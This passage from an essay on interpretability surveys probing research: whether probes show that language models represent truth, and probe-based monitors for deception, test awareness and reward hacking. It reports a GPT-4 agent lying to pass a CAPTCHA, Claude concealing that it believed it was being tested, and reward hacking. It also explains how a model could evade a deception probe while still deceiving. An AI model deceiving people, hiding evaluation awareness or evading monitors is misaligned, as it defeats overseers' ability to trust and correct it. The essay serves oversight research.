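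The remaining dimension, functionality, is close to Harding's use condition. Activity in a brain area could predict whether the person eats the apple without influencing the decision, simply because the area receives input from the neurons that represent ripeness. Only an intervention can firmly rule out this possibility. In monkeys, for example, stimulating neurons that respond most to one direction of motion makes the animals more likely to report that direction.

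Even a successful intervention can leave it unclear which attribute is represented. Magnetic stimulation of the parietal cortex impairs people's judgements of how many objects they see, so the area apparently contributes to judging number. But in one scanning study, the number that produced the strongest response there depended on the size of the objects, so the area may represent a mixture of number and size. Pohl and colleagues mention another possibility, that neurons represent number separately only when the task requires it; a response that changes with the task can still be a representation.

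Pohl and colleagues accept that representations can be inaccurate, as when someone who knows little about trees represents an oak as a beech, but they do not make misrepresentation a separate dimension of their framework. They aim to organise the evidence that neuroscientists use, not to settle what a representation is.

### Does a system know what it makes easier to predict?

Hewitt takes a more permissive view in *Conditional Probing and Usable Information*: "a system knows exactly what it makes easier to predict." He imagines three boxes that receive logical formulas. The problem is to assign 0 or 1 to each variable in a formula so that the formula is true. No known method does this quickly for every large formula.

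When a formula has a solution, the gold box prints it as a list of zeros and ones. The unk box prints the same solution in the words "blep" and "fren", but a coin toss when the box was built decided which word stands for 1. The id box prints a different serial number for each formula.

Hewitt attributes knowledge of the solutions to the gold box and also to the unk box, because a very simple decoder can translate its two words. The id box lacks this knowledge because its serial number identifies the formula, and so determines the answer, but the formula still has to be solved. Hewitt thinks neural networks are often like the unk box, in that they have done much of the work towards an answer and a probe completes it.

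This view doesn't require the network to use the information. Hewitt defends this by arguing that researchers adapt the same network to many tasks, so it is worth finding out what they could easily extract from it, even if its current outputs don't depend on that information. This is a good reason to study extractability, but the view also attributes knowledge to networks that have learned nothing. For example, the random layers in Alain and Bengio's digit network made digits easier to predict before any training. By the same standard, LLaMA-2-13B knows whether a text contains exactly one of "Alice" and "not". We can use "know" in this way, but such knowledge needn't explain anything the network does.

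### Information held in reserve

The models that Ravichander and colleagues trained on past-tense sentences are a hard case for the use condition, because probes could recover tense from them even though their task never required it. Harding defines representation relative to a task, so if ablating tense did not affect performance, the models would not represent tense for the task of comparing sentences. They might still represent it for another task, including one they are given only after further training.

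Dretske's account could give a different answer, because it says a state's function depends on its history. If the earlier training of the word vectors rewarded information about tense, as it may have, the vectors could keep the function of indicating tense, just as a smoke detector keeps its function after someone disconnects the siren. Models that started with random word vectors had no such history, but probes could still predict tense from these models better than chance. On Dretske's account, that information has no function until further training gives it one. We can't tell from a probe's score alone whether information is left over from an earlier task or was never useful.

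Back-up copies cause a different problem for the use test. If several positions carry the same attribute, as they probably do for grammatical number in BERT's eighth layer, each position can fail the test even if the model depends on them together. Harding suggests looking at how an edit changes the predictions readable from each later layer, before other parts of the model hide its effect. Ablating all the known copies at once would be a more direct test.

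### Concepts, propositions and goals

A probe for "cat" detects a concept, whereas a belief concerns a whole proposition, such as "the cat is on the mat". Chalmers argues that we need propositions to understand what a model is doing. For example, the concepts "kill" and "humans" could be active whether the model represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans".

Probes can also detect some propositions. Researchers have trained them on models that read about small invented worlds, to predict whether a statement such as "the key is in the chest" is true there. The Othello probes similarly predict what is on a particular square. A group led by Feng combined probes that identify names and countries with another that matches each name to its country, so that together they can produce "Greg lives in Italy". According to Chalmers, the method is still far from finding propositions that nobody specified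 in advance.

A model could represent the proposition "I win this game" as a fact, a goal or a supposition, so identifying the proposition is not enough to describe the state fully. Chalmers notes that probes are better suited to states that resemble beliefs, since researchers can label what is true in an artificial world. They can't label a model's goals in the same way unless they have independent evidence of them.

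Some features of a model may not represent anything, despite their names. Researchers found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active when the model flattered its user, and labelled it "sycophancy". Chalmers points out that a system can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy. Even if amplifying the feature made the model more flattering, the feature might be only part of the mechanism that produces flattery. Under the misrepresentation condition, a feature that represents sycophancy should be able to indicate flattery where there is none, and that error should be able to mislead the model. If the feature's activity simply makes the model flatter people, it cannot misrepresent anything.

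### Is representation only a useful description?

Some philosophers doubt that representational content is a real property of internal states. According to Wu, Frances Egan treats this content as part of a theorist's interpretation. Harding also allows that all explanations of language models in terms of representation may be false. A model's weights and activations determine its output, so the output can be calculated in full without mentioning nouns or verbs.

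Chalmers accepts that such a calculation might predict a model's behaviour better, but argues that people could hardly follow it and that it would miss generalisations. If BERT treats the noun "waltzes" as a verb, we can expect similar mistakes with "tangos", which can also be a noun or a verb. A list of activations for one sentence would give us no reason to expect them. If representation is only a useful description, it is useful because it supports such predictions, and Harding's tests still help to distinguish descriptions that predict a model's errors from those that don't.

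A system can pass the tests without having a mind. A thermostat's sensor carries information about a room's temperature, and the thermostat uses that information to control the heating. If we hold a candle under the sensor in a cold room, the heating switches off, and it switches on again when we cool the sensor to the room's true temperature. The sensor therefore meets all three conditions. Chalmers is willing to say that a thermostat represents the temperature, though it may have no beliefs in the ordinary sense.

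The philosophers Hutto and Myin would not call this representation, because they reserve the term for states that depend on language. *Radicalizing Enactivism?* replies that this makes the disagreement merely verbal, and proposes "schmepresentations" for the states that cognitive scientists study. Heating the thermostat's sensor or correcting a part of speech in BERT would have the same result whichever word we used.

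## Does a truth probe show that a model represents truth?

Language models sometimes give answers that conflict with information they seem to have. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) mention an agent based on GPT-4 that persuaded someone to help it with a CAPTCHA by claiming to be a vision-impaired human. The agent's written reasoning revealed the plan, but a model could deceive people without writing out its reasoning. If a probe could detect from a model's activations whether the model treats a statement as true, researchers could compare the result with the model's answer.

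However, several attributes usually accompany truth. A probe that detected any of those in the table would do well at separating ordinary true statements from false ones.

| Attribute | A false statement that has it |
|---|---|
| Likely text | "The city of Paris is not in France." (After "not in", LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" a higher probability than any other country.) |
| Commonly believed | "People use only a tenth of their brains." |
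| True according to the speaker | "The Earth is flat", said by a character who believes it |
| Held true by the model | Any mistake that the model learned in training |

A lie detector has to detect the last attribute, because a model that repeats a mistake it has learned is not lying.

### A search without labels

People can label only what they know, and they sometimes label it wrongly. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses no labels. Its method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks for a direction that behaves as truth should, using the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

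CCS turns a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No", and takes the model's activation vector for each. It subtracts the average "Yes" vector from every "Yes" vector, and does the same for "No", so that the probe cannot simply detect the last word. A linear probe then gives the two texts probabilities of being true, p₊ and p₋. Training minimises the average over all pairs of

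loss = [p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second penalises assigning 0.5 to both. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and 0.9 and 0.9 give 1.45. The loss does not determine which side of the boundary is "true", so Burns and colleagues tried both assignments and reported the higher accuracy.

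Across ten datasets and five models, CCS had an average accuracy of 71.2 per cent. The models' own answers, adjusted so that the models chose both options equally often, were 67.2 per cent accurate, and a linear probe trained with labels was 83.7 per cent accurate. CCS also transferred between tasks. When Burns and colleagues trained it only on Amazon reviews, its average accuracy on the other datasets was 71.8 per cent.

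One experiment came close to testing whether CCS can find the right answer when a model gives a wrong one. Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to try to make the models imitate the mistakes. Most models were unaffected, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while that of CCS rose from 82.1 to 83.8. Correctly answered questions had a similar effect on UnifiedQA, so although it seems to have represented right answers that it did not give, the unusual prompt may have confused it without leading it to imitate falsehoods. Burns and colleagues did not test CCS on models that were lying.

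These results show that the right answers were linearly readable, and often prominent enough to find without labels. The direction along which the differences between paired vectors varied most gave 70.1 per cent accuracy, almost as high as CCS. Nobody edited the activations, so the results do not show that the models used this direction.

### Probes that fail on "not"

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on labelled data to detect whether statements were true. Levinstein and Herrmann then tested these probes in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. According to Marks and Tegmark, the probes failed to generalise even to statements containing "not", and CCS had similar problems.

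A simple shortcut could produce this failure. Suppose a probe detects whether a statement pairs two associated things, such as Paris and France. It will classify "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan" correctly, but it will get both wrong once we insert "not". The probe extracts truth from affirmative statements, but the direction it uses does not encode truth explicitly, because the same value indicates truth in affirmative statements and falsehood in negated ones. Another direction might still indicate truth in both kinds of statement.

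Marks and Tegmark looked for a representation of truth in three LLaMA-2 models. They wrote simple statements about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, along with negated or reversed versions. Then they trained probes on one topic and tested them on others. In the two larger models, with 13 and 70 billion parameters, they trained probes on statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and their "smaller than" counterparts. These probes correctly classified more than 95 per cent of the statements about Spanish words as true or false.

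The geometry depended on the layer and the size of the model. In the early layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction from false to true statements about cities was opposite to the direction for their negations. The two directions were at right angles in later layers and eventually aligned. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the activations contain both truth and something like "close association", and that larger models represent the more general attribute more strongly. This would also explain why probes transferred better after training on statements together with their opposites, since close association then no longer predicts the label.

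To test whether truth probes were only detecting likely text, researchers trained other probes on text that stated no facts and ended in either the model's most probable next word or its hundredth most probable. These probes worked on the Spanish translations, where truth and log probability had a correlation of 0.95. They scored worse than chance on some other datasets, especially those where likely statements tended to be false, such as the negated translations, where the correlation was −0.89. The truth probes must therefore have detected more than likelihood.

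This is good evidence that the larger models explicitly encode something close to truth, across the topics and sentence forms tested. But Marks and Tegmark used only simple, uncontroversial statements, and they acknowledge that they cannot distinguish "true" from "commonly believed".

### Making a model treat a false statement as true

Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the models used these directions. They gave a model two labelled translations, then a third followed by "This statement is:", and compared its probabilities for "TRUE" and "FALSE". If D is the first probability minus the second, the effect of an edit on false statements is

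effect = (D after the edit − D before) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

An effect of 0 means the edit changed nothing, and 1 means the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labelled true ones. For edits in the other direction, true and false are swapped. The table compares directions from three kinds of probe. The difference in means is the average vector of the true statements minus that of the false ones, and logistic regression is a standard way to fit a linear probe.

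| Training data and probe | 13B: false to true | 13B: true to false | 70B: false to true | 70B: true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and negations: logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations: CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Cities and negations: difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Likely text: logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
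| Likely text: difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The probes had very similar accuracy on the translations, but their directions had very different effects, so accuracy was again not a reliable guide to which direction had the most influence. The edits support the claim that the models use a truth-related direction, at least when prompted to label statements.

The last row makes it less certain that this direction represents truth itself. A direction learned from likely and unlikely text had up to 70 per cent of the full effect, although it predicted truth poorly on other datasets. All the edited statements were unnegated translations, for which "true" and "likely" nearly coincide. Repeating the edits on negated translations would separate the two better, because likely negated translations tend to be false.

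Harding's conditions require that the state can be wrong. The experiment does not test this, because Marks and Tegmark chose facts that the models were very likely to know.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice's opinion

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can achieve the lowest possible CCS loss, so the loss does not single out truth.

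Suppose the questions ask about the sentiment of film reviews, and we add "Banana" to a random half of them and "Shed" to the rest. Let e be +1 if a text gives the answer "positive" and −1 if it gives "negative". Let s be +1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one, and let b be +1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed". A text is true when e × s is +1. The two texts in each pair have opposite values of e × s, but they also have opposite values of e × b, so a probe that reads e × b is perfectly consistent and confident too. Subtracting the average for each answer removes e but neither product. Both products are XORs, and Marks's later experiment on XORs grew out of a discussion of this result.

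The proof shows that such a probe can exist, but not that it will be linear or that training will find it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran the experiment on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. With the extra words, the unsupervised methods predicted sentiment no better than chance. Many CCS probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" with 100 per cent accuracy, while others that differed only in their random starting weights did not. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that CCS removes the most prominent difference between the paired texts, but the next most prominent one need not be knowledge.

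A more realistic version inserted "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe could do this by detecting only whether the word in Alice's opinion matches the word in the answer. The result therefore doesn't show that the probes had found "true according to Alice".

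In another experiment, the prompt showed Alice classifying texts by topic. She answered correctly except when the text was about a company, because she disliked capitalism. On texts for which the prompt did not give her answer, almost half of the CCS probes predicted her wrong answer about companies but did well on other topics. Other unsupervised methods mostly gave the correct topic.

A probe trained with labels worked well in all these experiments, so the right answers were still readable despite the extra words and opinions. The difficulty was finding the right direction without labels. Burns had suggested that a model might contain only a few truth-like features, which researchers could list and check one by one. Farquhar and colleagues expect many more, because features for what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe help a model predict internet text, and each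 set of beliefs can be consistent.

Labels don't fully solve this problem either. They can separate truth from Alice's opinion if the examples include cases where the two differ. But they record what people believe, so they can't identify what a model represents as true when the model is wrong or has information that people lack.

### Why would training produce a truth direction?

A model trained to predict text has no obvious need to represent truth, since people also write falsehoods. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) describes one way truth could become useful. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer on artificial data in which true statements occurred with true statements and false ones with false ones. In such data, recognising that one statement is false helps the model predict the next. The transformer memorised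 individual facts within a few steps. It then learned, more slowly, to separate true from false statements linearly, and its predictions improved. Experiments on pretrained language models supported this pattern.

This is a reason for training to produce a truth direction but not an accidental XOR. On Dretske's account, that could give the direction the function of indicating truth. But a model can learn facts only from its training text. If most texts repeat a myth, the same process could produce a direction for "agrees with what most texts say", which would be wrong whenever the common belief is false.

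### Standards for belief

Farquhar and colleagues report that Levinstein and Herrmann also objected to the reasoning behind CCS, arguing that consistency alone cannot guarantee that a probe has found truth. Levinstein and Herrmann later proposed four standards for calling an internal state a belief. The state should usually be right about things we would expect the model to know (accuracy), respect logical relations such as that between a statement and its negation (coherence), and work in the same way across subjects (uniformity). The model should also act on it (use).

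CCS searches for coherence. Accuracy corresponds to extractability, and uniformity is close to explicit encoding. The direction that Marks and Tegmark found meets all four standards to some degree, but only for simple factual statements, and the evidence that the model uses it comes from a single labelling task. In other cases, a probe meets some standards but not others. The probe in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, for example, was perfectly accurate, but steering along its direction failed.

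Even a state that met all four standards for truth would not be enough to detect deception. An actor who says "I am the king of Denmark" believes the sentence is false but isn't deceiving anyone. To identify a lie, we also need to know that the speaker wants the listener to believe what they said.

### Monitors for deception and test awareness

Researchers have since tried to probe for deception directly, as in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). Later work concentrates on where such probes fail. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) examines failures involving role-play and spurious correlations, and *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) argues for probes that target particular kinds of deception. Researchers are also still studying how well truth probes generalise, including to logical transformations and question answering (*Probing the Geometry of Truth*,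 2025).

Another concern is that a model might recognise a safety test and behave well only while it lasts. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that Anthropic used to look for test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. One copy of the language model turns an activation vector into a written description, and another turns the description back into a vector. Training rewards the pair for reconstructing the original vector. The descriptions revealed cases in which, according to the paper, Claude believed it was being evaluated but did not say so.

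The tool needs no list of attributes, but like any powerful probe it may make inferences of its own, so a description could contain an inference that Claude had not made. The training also does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their cases with other methods, including changes to the prompt. Without such checks, the descriptions would not be enough to support the claim that "Claude believed" something.

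Demand for such monitors is growing because models' written reasoning reveals less than it used to. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic already runs some production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but its interpretability team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

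### Prediction or explanation?

A monitor that only has to predict an event may not need to show that the model represents anything. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (Goodfire, 2026) describes probes that detect an internal signal accompanying reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by cheating instead of doing the task. A signal that reliably accompanies cheating is enough for deciding when to stop a training run or send a transcript to a person for review. The claim that models "know" they are cheating would also require evidence about how they use the signal.

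Reliable extraction is already hard when the event is rare. Suppose one response in 10,000 is deceptive, and a probe catches 95 per cent of deceptive responses but also flags 1 per cent of honest ones. It will flag about 101 of every 10,000 responses, and probably only one of those will be deceptive. This may be acceptable if a second check is easy, but not if each flag shuts down a service.

The monitor also has to work on the inputs it will receive in use. If it detects a correlate of deception, such as a formal tone, it will fail when the correlation changes. A developer who can collect labelled examples from the new setting can measure this failure and retrain the probe. The developer can't do this if the model represents facts that people cannot verify. To trust the probe in that case, the developer needs some reason to think that it detects what the model represents as true, rather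 than what people believe or what a character would say.

Training a model on the monitor's output also requires more than that the attribute be extractable. Suppose developers penalise every response that the probe flags. The model can avoid the penalty by becoming honest, or by no longer producing the pattern that the probe detects. If that pattern plays no part in the deception, the model can stop producing it and still deceive as well as before, and the probe will no longer detect the deception.

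Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved towards practical uses of this kind. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a shift from ambitiously trying to reverse-engineer networks to solving specific safety problems directly. A useful prediction may be enough for many of those problems.

Investigating an incident is different because the purpose is to explain what happened. Lindsey notes that such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Suppose an agent attacks a real computer system, and a probe applied to its activations just beforehand outputs "this is a test". The agent may have attacked because it believed the system was a simulation, or the probe may have responded to wording that resembles a test. Investigators could replay the incident with the activations edited to indicate a real system. If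 the agent then did not attack, and the same edit did not change its behaviour on unrelated tasks, that would be evidence that the supposed belief contributed to the attack.
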